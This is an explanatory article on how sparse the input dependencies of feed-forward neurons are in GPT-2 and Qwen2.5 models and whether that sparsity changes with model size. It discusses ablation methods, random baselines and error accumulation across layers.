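# Sparse neuron dependencies in language models and how they change with model size

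## What sparse dependencies are and what model size could change

A neuron in a language model has sparse dependencies when a researcher can reproduce much of its activity from a small share of its inputs, even though the network's design lets it draw on almost everything computed before it. This matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, because a person can inspect forty inputs to a neuron but not forty thousand. The most direct measurements come from small models. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) covers models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while companies deploy models many times that size.

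### Layers, the residual stream and the neuron

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so a subject can influence the choice of verb several words later. The feed-forward block (FFN, also called MLP) processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

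An FFN neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. It has an input weight vector w and an output vector u. At each position the model takes the dot product of w with the normalised residual stream x, adds a constant b, and applies a nonlinear function σ that squashes most negative values towards zero:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation, and the model adds a times u back to the stream. "Reading" and "writing" are shorthand for these two operations.

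Because the stream is a sum, the quantity inside σ is a sum too. Suppose the upstream components (earlier neurons and the output dimensions of attention blocks) have activations c₁, c₂, … and output vectors u₁, u₂, …. Then, leaving aside the normalisation and a term for the token itself,

w · x = c₁(w · u₁) + c₂(w · u₂) + c₃(w · u₃) + …

Each product w · uₛ depends only on the trained weights. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they act as direct connections between units that may be many layers apart. Every upstream component has a virtual weight to every later neuron, so the connections are nominally dense. But a term matters little if its virtual weight is close to zero, or if the component's activation hardly varies and so only shifts the sum by a constant. The fewer terms that remain after excluding these, the sparser the neuron's dependencies are.

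### Why superposition suggests broad dependence

Superposition is a good reason to expect many. It is the representation of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this text is French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in tiny networks trained to compress and recover artificial features. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network represented more of them, at oblique angles. Features at oblique angles interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are rare, because few are active together and the nonlinearity filters out small amounts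 of noise. Neurons in such a network are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, rather than monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one.

If a model has to "smear" a concept across many neurons, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) put it in *Circuit Tracing*, a later neuron that uses the concept presumably has to collect it from many places. The stream is also crowded, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some virtual weights will be large for no useful reason.

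Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They rewrote the model as roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, and deleted the 70% with the least effect on its predictions. The loss rose by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error). But 47.6% of the weights they sampled lowered the loss on average, though often by tiny amounts. So superposition leaves many weights that can be removed with little effect, but also many that help slightly. They suspect that describing the same model in other units would give a sparser picture, which means that any sparsity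 figure depends partly on the choice of units.

### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "sparse" for at least four things.

| Quantity | What it measures | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | how few neurons are active on any one token | share of neurons |
| Dependency sparsity | how few upstream components suffice to reproduce a neuron's activity | retained fraction: the share of upstream components left intact, so lower is sparser |
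| Circuit size | how few components suffice for one task | count of neurons or connections |
| Weight sparsity | how few weights differ from zero | share of parameters |

They need not move together, as two invented models show:

- Model A has 1,000 upstream neurons, of which 50 are active on a typical token, and a certain later neuron needs 400 of the 1,000.
- Model B has 1,000 upstream neurons, of which 300 are active on a typical token, and the later neuron needs 40.

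Model A has sparser activations, while model B has sparser dependencies. In A, different tokens activate different neurons, and 400 of them matter over a whole corpus. In B, many neurons fire at once, but most of their output vectors are at right angles to the later neuron's input vector. If both models were trained in the ordinary way, they would not differ in weight sparsity, because ordinary training leaves nearly every weight nonzero. Making most weights zero requires pruning or a constraint during training. Either model might need only a few dozen neurons for a narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, because such a task uses only a small part of the network.

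### Count against share

Even if neurons in a larger model depend on the same fraction of their upstream components, each neuron can have many more inputs to examine. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions and 6,400 neurons per layer. A neuron in the top layer has 43,008 upstream components in GPT-2 small and 377,600 in GPT-2 XL, counting neurons in earlier layers and attention dimensions up to and including its own layer. Retaining 10% of these components leaves about 4,300 inputs in GPT-2 small and 37,800 in GPT-2 XL. For the neuron in GPT-2 XL to need only 4,300 inputs, the retained fraction would have to fall to about 1.1%.

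Larger models also have more neurons to explain. Across the whole network, 10% of the possible connections into FFN neurons is about 81 million in GPT-2 small and 5.8 billion in GPT-2 XL, a 72-fold increase for a 12-fold increase in parameters. A larger model can therefore be just as sparse as a smaller one and still take much more work to interpret.

The number of neurons of a given kind can grow while their share of all neurons falls. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur across independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through two models at a time and matched a pair of neurons when each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation of activity. Across four model families, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as the total number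 of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The totals ran from 40 thousand to 2 million, a 50-fold range. Over that range, the power law implies that the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons falls to between a seventh and a third of its starting value.

### Testing what a neuron or a task needs

The standard test is to leave some components intact, disable the rest and check what the model can still do. Mean ablation disables a component by replacing its activation with its average over a dataset. This removes the component's information about the particular input but keeps its typical contribution, which later neurons' biases are adjusted to. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it may produce activations unlike any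 the model normally has.

For a single neuron, one compares its input signal before and after the ablation. For a task, one needs a circuit C, a subset of the model's components and their connections, and a score m for performance. After "The parents", for instance, m could be the model's output score for "are" minus its score for "is". Write m(M) for the full model, m(∅) for the model with every component in the analysis ablated, and m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, each averaged over the test examples. Then

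faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left intact. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so, despite the name, lower completeness is better. For example, if the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4, and the model without the circuit 2, then faithfulness is 3/4 and completeness is 1/4.

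High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that the model needs it. For example, if two separate groups of neurons each encoded whether the subject is singular or plural, either group alone would pass the faithfulness test, and ablating only one would do no harm. The completeness score reveals this redundancy because it stays near 1 when a circuit leaves out a working duplicate.

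Knittel and Pfister's neuron-level tests, like any test that only keeps some inputs and checks the result, show that the inputs kept are sufficient. The fraction kept is an upper bound on the fraction needed, since a better selection method might find a smaller set that also works. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because if a selection method works less well in larger models, the measured fraction can rise even if the neurons don't depend on a larger share of their inputs.

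Sufficiency also means little without a random baseline. If a random 30% of the inputs preserves a neuron's activity as well as a chosen 30%, the experiment has found redundancy rather than selective dependence. Baselines matter even more when comparing model sizes, because a larger model has more candidates to search and therefore more chance matches. Dravid and colleagues checked for this by running their matching on untrained networks, where they found few matches and no systematic trend with size.

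### What changes along with parameter count

Adding parameters to a model always changes something else about it, usually several things, and any of these could affect the measured sparsity.

- Depth and width usually grow together. From GPT-2 small to XL the depth quadruples and the width roughly doubles. Extra depth adds upstream components and gives the errors from ablation more layers in which to accumulate; extra width gives output vectors more room to stay out of each other's way.
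- Training data differ in amount and mix, both between generations of models and often within one.
- Architecture changes between families. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Knittel and Pfister set beside GPT-2, handles token positions in attention differently and has gated feed-forward blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. Some large models also divide their feed-forward blocks into "experts" and run only a few per token, a design that Elhage and colleagues expected to reduce superposition.
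- Post-training, such as tuning a model to follow instructions, separates deployed systems from the base models that most researchers dissect. Knittel and Pfister leave open whether their result survives it.

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. It does not separate depth from width.

### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect larger models to spread their computation more widely. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the decline of monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better. Part of its evidence is an experiment on Pythia models of 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, in which switching off a French-specific neuron raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. This is weak evidence for a general law, because a larger model has more neurons of every kind, possibly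 including a second French one, and losing any single neuron should affect it less anyway. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses a broader sample of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons per model size. It reports that the gap between a neuron's response to the feature that activates it most and its response to everything else narrows as models grow.

The contrary expectation is that neurons in wider models should each respond to fewer features. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis as the view that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, arise from the network's limited width. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that some neurons must be shared between features whenever there are at least as many features as neurons. If a larger model also learns more features, the shortage of neurons could persist. *Superposition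 Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that earlier theories of scaling assumed weak superposition, which may not describe large language models well.

Dravid and colleagues assume that a network always represents more features than it has neurons, that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, and that feature importance falls off as a power law. Under these assumptions, more of the important features have their own neuron in a larger network, but the number of mixed neurons grows even faster. This fits their measurements, in which the neurons that recur across models become more selective with size and the rest stay mixed. It would also explain, at least in part, the result in *Learning Towards Emergence*, because a random sample of neurons reflects the share of single-feature neurons, which can fall even as their number rises.

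All of this evidence concerns what neurons respond to, not how many inputs they depend on. A clean French detector might combine weak evidence from thousands of upstream neurons, while a polysemantic neuron might rely on only two or three for each of its meanings. Still, the natural guess is that wider spreading raises the retained fraction as models grow and that cleaner units lower it. If the population splits the way Dravid and colleagues describe, the average over all neurons could stay flat even as both effects occur.

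## How many inputs a neuron needs in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Knittel and Pfister (July 2026) measured the retained fraction directly. For every FFN neuron in five models, they ranked the upstream components by estimated influence and kept a small share from the top. They replaced the rest with their averages and compared the neuron's input signal before and after. The method uses only the model's weights and some statistics about typical activations, and it requires no training.

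### Splitting a neuron's input into contributions

The residual stream is the sum of each upstream component's output vector u times its activation c. For an attention dimension, c is one entry of the vector that the attention block gathers from the positions it attends to. The sum also includes the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token), the positional embedding and the bias terms, each with c equal to 1.

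GPT-2 normalises this sum before the neuron uses it: it subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, Z. The subtraction is linear, so one can apply it to every output vector separately, and Z is the same for all components at a given position. The neuron's pre-activation, meaning the value that goes into the nonlinearity σ, is therefore

z = [c₁(w · u₁) + c₂(w · u₂) + …] / Z + b

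Here w and b include the learned scale and shift that follow the normalisation. The formula is exact, and each term divided by Z is one component's contribution.

Because a constant contribution only shifts the total, Knittel and Pfister score a component by how much its contribution varies across text. Since w · u is a constant in a trained model, the variance splits into two factors:

relevance = Var[(c/Z)(w · u)] = (w · u)² × Var(c/Z)

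A component with a dot product of 0.5 and an activation variance of 0.04 has a relevance of 0.01, as does one with a dot product of 0.1 and a variance of 1. A component whose normalised activation never changes has zero relevance, however closely its output vector aligns with w. The variance only has to be estimated once per component, so scoring every pair in a model takes little compute.

The score measures each component separately, but the variance of a sum also depends on how its terms vary together. Two large contributions that always cancel both rank high, and a hundred small ones that rise and fall together can all rank low. A method that accounted for these correlations might need fewer components.

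For the test itself, Knittel and Pfister keep the K highest-ranked components and set every other activation to its average c̄, which gives the patched pre-activation

z̃ = [sum over kept components of c(w · u) + sum over the rest of c̄(w · u)] / Z + b

Two details make this test easier to pass. The embeddings always stay in, whatever K is, and don't count towards the retained fraction. Z also comes from the unmodified run, as do the activations of the kept components, so errors in one neuron never reach another. (A separate test, which masks all layers at once, removes that protection.)

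### Models, text and scores

The five models are the four sizes of GPT-2, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 490 million. The text comes from MiniPile, a subset of the Pile, which is an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, dialogue, books, science and code. *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models* (Kaddour, 2023) describes how Kaddour sorted the Pile's documents into 220 clusters, removed 38 that contained text such as near-duplicates, navigation bars and product specifications, and kept a million documents for training and 10,000 for testing. Knittel and Pfister estimated averages and variances on part of the training set and measured fidelity on part of the test set. An input that matters only on rare text, or on the kinds of text Kaddour removed, will have a low variance in these statistics and drop out of the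 ranking.

They used two measures of fidelity. The first is the Pearson correlation between a neuron's actual and patched pre-activations across tokens, averaged over the neurons in a layer. The second is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen active token has a higher patched value than a randomly chosen inactive one. A neuron counts as meaningfully active on a token if its activation exceeds 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measure drops if the patched signal is too weak overall, as long as the values stay in proportion (for the correlation) or the tokens stay in the right order (for the AUROC).

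### What a small share preserves

Correlations and AUROC scores were high in all five models when the retained fraction was 10% or more. At 5%, AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers.

First-layer neurons need an even smaller share of their inputs, and fidelity fell only mildly when 1% were kept. This is partly because their activations depend almost entirely on the embeddings, which the test never removes. The test counts only the attention dimensions of the neuron's own layer, since there are no earlier neurons, so 1% is about 8 components in GPT-2 small and 16 in GPT-2 XL. An earlier study of GPT-2 small also found a first-layer neuron closely tied to the embeddings. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild neurons' input weights as plain sums of other vectors in the model. For one first-layer neuron, the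 best match was a sum of the embeddings for "remarked", "commented", "complained", "said" and similar words.

The kept components were also spread unevenly across layers. With 15% retained, a disproportionate share came from the layers just before the target. Some layers supplied more than others to many later targets, and in the GPT-2 models these layers were mostly in the upper half. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost none of the components kept for later neurons came from the first attention block. Someone tracing a neuron's inputs by hand could therefore start with the nearest layers and skip some distant ones.

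Fidelity was least even across layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the early and late layers scored notably higher than the middle ones. The comparison with GPT-2 is also loose, partly because a gated Qwen neuron multiplies two values and the neuron-level test patches only one of them, the nonlinear gate. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the model's 14 query heads also share two key-value heads, so many of its attention dimensions draw on the same values and probably vary together more than GPT-2's do. A score that ignores this correlation may do worse. It is unclear whether this explains the lower fidelity in the middle layers, and the effects of design and size can't be separated with only one Qwen model.

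Knittel and Pfister also tested the components of the relevance score in the middle layer of each model. Ranking by the dot product alone did nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the activation variance visibly improved results, especially at low retained fractions. They suggest that activation variances are more spread out in these two models, so knowing them adds information. The effect doesn't follow model size, since GPT-2 medium falls between GPT-2 small and large, which don't show it.

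Ranking by activation variance alone, which gives every neuron in a layer the same list, did much worse everywhere. This baseline is a little weaker than it could be because it ignores the length of a component's output vector, and a component with a long output vector can affect every later neuron. Random selection did worst, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.86, depending on the model, when 25% of components were retained, so the inputs are not interchangeable.

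The last of these experiments combined dependency sparsity with activation sparsity. For each token, Knittel and Pfister set every upstream activation outside the top 15%, or the top 5%, of its layer to its average non-firing value, and then applied the usual selection. The fidelity curves barely changed. They conclude that far fewer inputs contribute on any one token than the retained fraction suggests. By their estimate, if a neuron keeps 10% of its inputs and 5% of upstream neurons are active, about 0.5% of all upstream neurons contribute. Multiplying the two percentages assumes that relevance and activity are unrelated. The score favours components whose activations vary a lot, and these probably include many that fire often, so the true share may be higher. A different 0.5% may also contribute on the next token, so understanding what the neuron does in general still requires examining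 the full 10%.

### From shares to counts

Knittel and Pfister give the depth and widths of all five models, so the earlier count for a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small and XL can be repeated for the other three. The figures below are calculated from those widths and exclude embeddings and biases.

| Model | Parameters | Upstream components of a last-layer neuron | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
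| GPT-2 small | 124M | 43,008 | 2,150 | 4,301 | 10,752 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 118,784 | 5,939 | 11,878 | 29,696 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 225,280 | 11,264 | 22,528 | 56,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 377,600 | 18,880 | 37,760 | 94,400 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490M | 133,376 | 6,669 | 13,338 | 33,344 |

Inspecting 10% of a last-layer neuron's inputs, at a minute each, would take about 72 hours in GPT-2 small and 630 hours in GPT-2 XL. Knittel and Pfister describe their sparse graphs as a starting point for circuit analysis "at a complexity amenable to human inspection", which is hard to accept for a neuron with this many inputs. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare a Python function of 5 arguments with one of 32,000 and call the larger one nearly impossible to reason about. A last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL still has more than 32,000 inputs after 90% are removed.

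The compound figure is more manageable. For a single token, 0.5% of the upstream neurons is about 170 neurons in GPT-2 small and 1,500 in GPT-2 XL, plus some attention dimensions. A patient researcher could read 170 inputs, but the count still grows about ninefold between the two models.

Ranking the inputs may help more than the totals suggest if a few inputs dominate and the rest form a long tail of small corrections. A fixed retained fraction hides this because it weighs the first input and the four-thousandth equally. Learned features can have the same problem. The LessWrong forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes each feature as typically slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier ones unless training discourages such links.

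### What chance alone would give

Keeping only the largest terms of a sum preserves much of it, even when the terms are random. The following calculation, which is not from Knittel and Pfister, shows how much.

Suppose that the contributions to a neuron vary independently of one another, that all upstream activations have the same variance, and that the dot products w · u follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. Keep the share p with the largest dot products in absolute size. Let t be the cutoff that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in absolute size with probability p, and φ(t) the height of the Gaussian curve at t. The kept components then carry a fraction

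F = p + 2tφ(t)

of the variance of the pre-activation. Because the kept and dropped parts are independent, the correlation between the patched and the actual value is √F. For p = 10%, t is 1.645 and φ(t) is 0.103, so F is 0.44 and the correlation 0.66. A random choice of components would keep a fraction p of the variance and give a correlation of √p, or 0.32.

Comparing this with the AUROC scores also requires an assumption about how often a neuron is active. The values in the table are based on the assumptions that a neuron is active on 5% of tokens and that its pre-activations are Gaussian.

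| Retained fraction | Variance kept | Correlation | AUROC | AUROC of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The formula does not depend on the number of components, so a network with 400,000 random inputs per neuron gives the same values as one with 40,000. The retained fraction would therefore stay constant as models grow even if training had produced no sparsity. Only the margin over chance can show whether larger models are more or less selective.

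There is such a margin. For random selection the calculation gives 0.79 at a retained fraction of 25%, inside the range of about 0.7 to 0.86 that Knittel and Pfister measured, so its assumptions are not far off for the middle layers. For targeted selection at 5% it gives 0.81, while they measured more than 0.9 in most layers. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, or half of the variance kept instead of 28%. A neuron with Gaussian weights would need about 13% of its inputs to do as well, or between 8% and 16% if neurons are active on 1% to 10% of tokens. At this level of fidelity, then, the trained networks are sparser than chance by a factor of perhaps two or three. (Knittel and Pfister show the correlations only as plotted curves, so AUROC is the easier measure to compare.)

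Some of the margin may have more ordinary causes. The embeddings are always kept, so an embedding that carried a third of a neuron's variance would alone raise the score at 5% from 0.81 to 0.9. But if the random baseline also kept the embeddings, as the patching formula implies, it would have scored about 0.89 with 25% of components, above anything Knittel and Pfister report for the middle layers. Embeddings can therefore explain only part of the margin there, though possibly more in early layers. Unequal activation variances would also raise the score that chance alone could produce, but they can't matter much in GPT-2 small, large and XL, where ranking by dot product alone did almost as well. The remaining explanation for those models is that a few dot products are larger than a Gaussian distribution would allow.

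Knittel and Pfister start from the weaker observation that most dot products are close to zero. Even random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.025 in the 1,600 of GPT-2 XL.

Keeping half of the variance also leaves the signal too weak. Under the same assumptions, a neuron that should be active on 5% of tokens would pass its threshold on only about 1% of tokens after patching. Correlation and AUROC don't reflect this drop at all, but it would affect the rest of the network.

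### The control that is missing

Real activations are not independent, even in an untrained network, so the calculation cannot replace running the same test on one. Knittel and Pfister report no such control. Their only chance baseline selects inputs at random within the trained model. It shows that their ranking finds the inputs that matter, but not that training is the reason so few inputs matter.

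A 2024 study by Knittel and colleagues has the same gap. They rebuilt the input weights of 30–50% of middle-layer neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, mostly from up to 40 vectors. A sixth-layer neuron in GPT-2 small has about 20,000 upstream components. If their output vectors were random directions, the sum of the 40 best-aligned ones would already have a cosine of about 0.6 with the neuron's weights. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Knittel and colleagues searched more narrowly, looking up only the closest neurons for each vector. Still, a cosine of 0.3 proves little without a baseline, and the coherent word lists they found for first-layer neurons are better evidence.

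Farnik and colleagues ran this control on a related quantity. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features from a large dictionary. They trained one on the input of a feed-forward block and one on its output, each with 32 features active at a time, and measured how strongly each active output feature responds to a small change in each active input feature, which gives at most 1,024 connections per token. Fewer of these connections were strong in Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, than in a copy with randomly reset weights. The difference was modest with ordinary autoencoders and large with autoencoders that were also trained to favour sparse connections. This is good evidence that training produces sparse computation of some kind, but it concerns learned features on either side of a single block,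 while Knittel and Pfister study the model's own neurons across all layers. The modest difference with ordinary autoencoders also suggests that units not selected for sparse connections may show little of this sparsity.

Comparisons between model sizes can mislead without randomised copies as a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies in which they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. The random copies scored clearly lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in the larger ones, and at 6.9 billion parameters the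 scores of trained and random models overlapped. Without the random copies, a rise in score with model size could have been mistaken for progress in interpretability, but the random copies' scores rose too.

The same procedure would suit the neuron-level test and take little compute, since the method requires no training. Heap and colleagues also made a version that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else. Running the test on that version would show how much of the fidelity comes from the embeddings that the test never removes.

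Knittel and Pfister note that their fractions are upper bounds and show only that the listed inputs are sufficient. They use a single list per neuron for all text, and they note that a list chosen separately for each piece of text could be shorter. Their results also come from one corpus and from small models without instruction tuning.

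## Where targeted selection loses its advantage over generic pruning

Testing neurons one at a time doesn't measure how a slightly wrong activation harms later layers. Knittel and Pfister therefore also masked the inputs of every FFN neuron in every layer at once, so that later layers received the neurons' imperfect outputs through the residual stream. Attention blocks and the output layer still received the whole stream, so some routes for information remained unmasked.

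The experiment measured perplexity on MiniPile test text for three of the earlier ways of choosing inputs: by relevance to each neuron (targeted selection), by activation variance alone (generic pruning), and at random. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Masking a random 25% of the connections already raised perplexity notably. Masking the 25% with the lowest relevance barely changed it.

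### Where the two curves approach each other

Perplexity rises under any method as the retained fraction falls, so Knittel and Pfister look for the point where the relevance curve steepens and the gap between it and the variance curve narrows. Once the gap has narrowed, giving each neuron its own list of inputs does little better than using a shared list.

The curves for targeted selection and generic pruning must meet at both ends. At 100% nothing is masked, and at 0% every neuron receives only embeddings and averages, whatever the ranking. Because the gap between the curves therefore opens and closes in every model, only the point where it starts to close is of interest.

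| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Retained fraction at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | around 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | around 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | between 25% and 15% |

Targeted selection loses its advantage over generic pruning at a higher retained fraction in the two larger GPT-2 models. This is the study's most direct evidence on scale, and it counts against the hope that larger models are sparser. The difference is much bigger in absolute numbers. In GPT-2 XL, 15% of a last-layer neuron's inputs is about 57,000, compared with at most 4,300 at the point where the advantage disappears in GPT-2 small.

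The point where targeted selection loses its advantage also depends on how well generic pruning works. If generic pruning worked better in a larger model, the gap would narrow sooner even if targeted selection worked as well as it did in the smaller one. To tell whether generic pruning improved or targeted selection got worse, one would have to compare each method's performance separately across model sizes, at the same retained fraction.

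### What depth alone could do

GPT-2 XL also has four times as many layers as GPT-2 small, and Knittel and Pfister note that errors multiply across layers. A simple model, not taken from their work, shows how much this could matter.

Let e be the error in the residual stream after some layer, as a share of the stream's variance. Suppose each layer passes on a fraction g of the error it inherits and adds a fresh error δ from its own masks. After L layers the total is

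e = δ(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

If g is 1, the total is Lδ, so a 48-layer model accumulates four times as much error as a 12-layer model when both keep the same fraction of inputs. The larger model then has to keep more inputs per neuron to stay equally accurate, even if its neurons are just as sparse.

To convert this into a retained fraction, we need to know how δ shrinks as neurons keep more inputs. The earlier calculation for random Gaussian inputs gives a rough curve, in which a neuron that keeps 7.5% of its inputs loses 63% of its input variance, and one that keeps 36% loses 16%. Suppose that δ is proportional to this loss, that the transition comes at the same total error in every model, and that GPT-2 small's transition is at 7.5%, the middle of the measured range. The model then predicts the following transitions.

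| Inherited error passed on per layer (g) | 12 layers | 24 layers | 36 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 7.5% | 22% | 31% | 36% |
| Measured in GPT-2 | 5–10% | 5–10% | about 15% | about 15% |

With g at 0.9, depth alone almost reproduces the values for GPT-2 large and XL. With g at 0.8, depth explains little of the shift. With g at 1, it predicts a much larger shift than the one measured, which would mean that individual neurons in GPT-2 XL are easier to reproduce from a small share of their inputs than those in GPT-2 small. The measurements are therefore compatible with dependencies becoming less sparse, staying equally sparse or becoming sparser as models grow.

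GPT-2 medium fits the depth explanation least well. It has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small but the same reported range, whereas the depth model gives 13% even when g is 0.9. Assuming the same δ for every language model may also be too pessimistic for deep ones, because each block in a deeper network contributes a smaller part of the final stream.

Pruning research gives some idea of g. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) argues that errors build up from the first layer to the last, so pruning an early layer harder increases the error in every later one. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that whether an error grows depends on its size and where it enters. They added random noise to the output of one layer at a time in the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B and tracked it to the end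 of the model. Noise at 1% of the size of the layer's output, which they consider typical of pruning, usually grew if it entered at an early layer and shrank relative to the stream if it entered at a middle or late one. Noise at 0.01% grew wherever it entered.

So g varies with the layer and the size of the error, and a single value is at best an average. Some of the shrinkage may also be dilution, because the stream gets larger with depth and an error that stays the same size becomes a smaller share of it. Still, Jing and colleagues define a useful ratio, the relative error at the last layer divided by the relative error where the noise entered. Measuring this ratio in all four GPT-2 models would replace the guess about g.

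### A small model that needs a larger share

Qwen2.5-0.5B needs a larger share of its inputs than GPT-2 large, even though it has fewer parameters. Depth can't explain the difference from GPT-2 medium either, since the two models have the same number of layers and a similar width.

The whole-model experiment was a harsher test for Qwen because Knittel and Pfister masked the inputs to both values that a gated neuron multiplies, not just the gate's. If the two values' relative errors are small and independent, the variance of the product's relative error is roughly the sum of their variances, so δ doubles. In the error model above, doubling δ at the same depth moves the transition from 7.5% to about 22%, which is within the range measured for Qwen. Masking only the gate's inputs would show whether the double masking explains Qwen's result.

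Qwen2.5-0.5B also learned from far more text than GPT-2 and may have less spare capacity. A similar pattern appears in weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025) found that LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small recent model, lost accuracy sharply at pruning ratios below 20%, while the older LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B withstood pruning ratios of up to 30–40%. They attribute this to the larger models having more redundant parameters than small, highly optimised ones.

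### Controls that would separate width from depth

Five models with three distinct results, described from plotted curves, are not enough for a scaling law. In the GPT-2 family, depth, width and parameter count also all rise together, so no statistical adjustment can separate them. There are better comparisons available:

- **Same depth, different width.** Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, with 1,024 and 2,048 stream dimensions.
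- **Same width, different depth.** Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have 2,048 dimensions, with 16 and 24 layers. All Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order.
- **Fewer masked layers.** Masking 12 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at a time would keep the model fixed and reduce the number of places where errors enter. If the transition then fell below 10%, accumulated error would be the likely cause of the higher value.
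- **One masked layer.** Masking a single layer and letting its error run through to the output would measure the fresh error and its later growth separately.

*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) provides a precedent in image networks, treating width, depth and the share of weights kept as separate variables in a law for pruned networks.

### Whether larger models tolerate more weight pruning

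The expectation that larger models tolerate pruning better comes mainly from work on weight pruning. *SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a method that removes weights without retraining, and reported that larger models lose much less accuracy at a fixed sparsity, relative to their unpruned versions. It removed 50–60% of the weights from two models with about 175 billion parameters with little loss in performance. Some newer results show the same pattern. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reported that removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 72.1% to 66.5%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4% to 47.6%.

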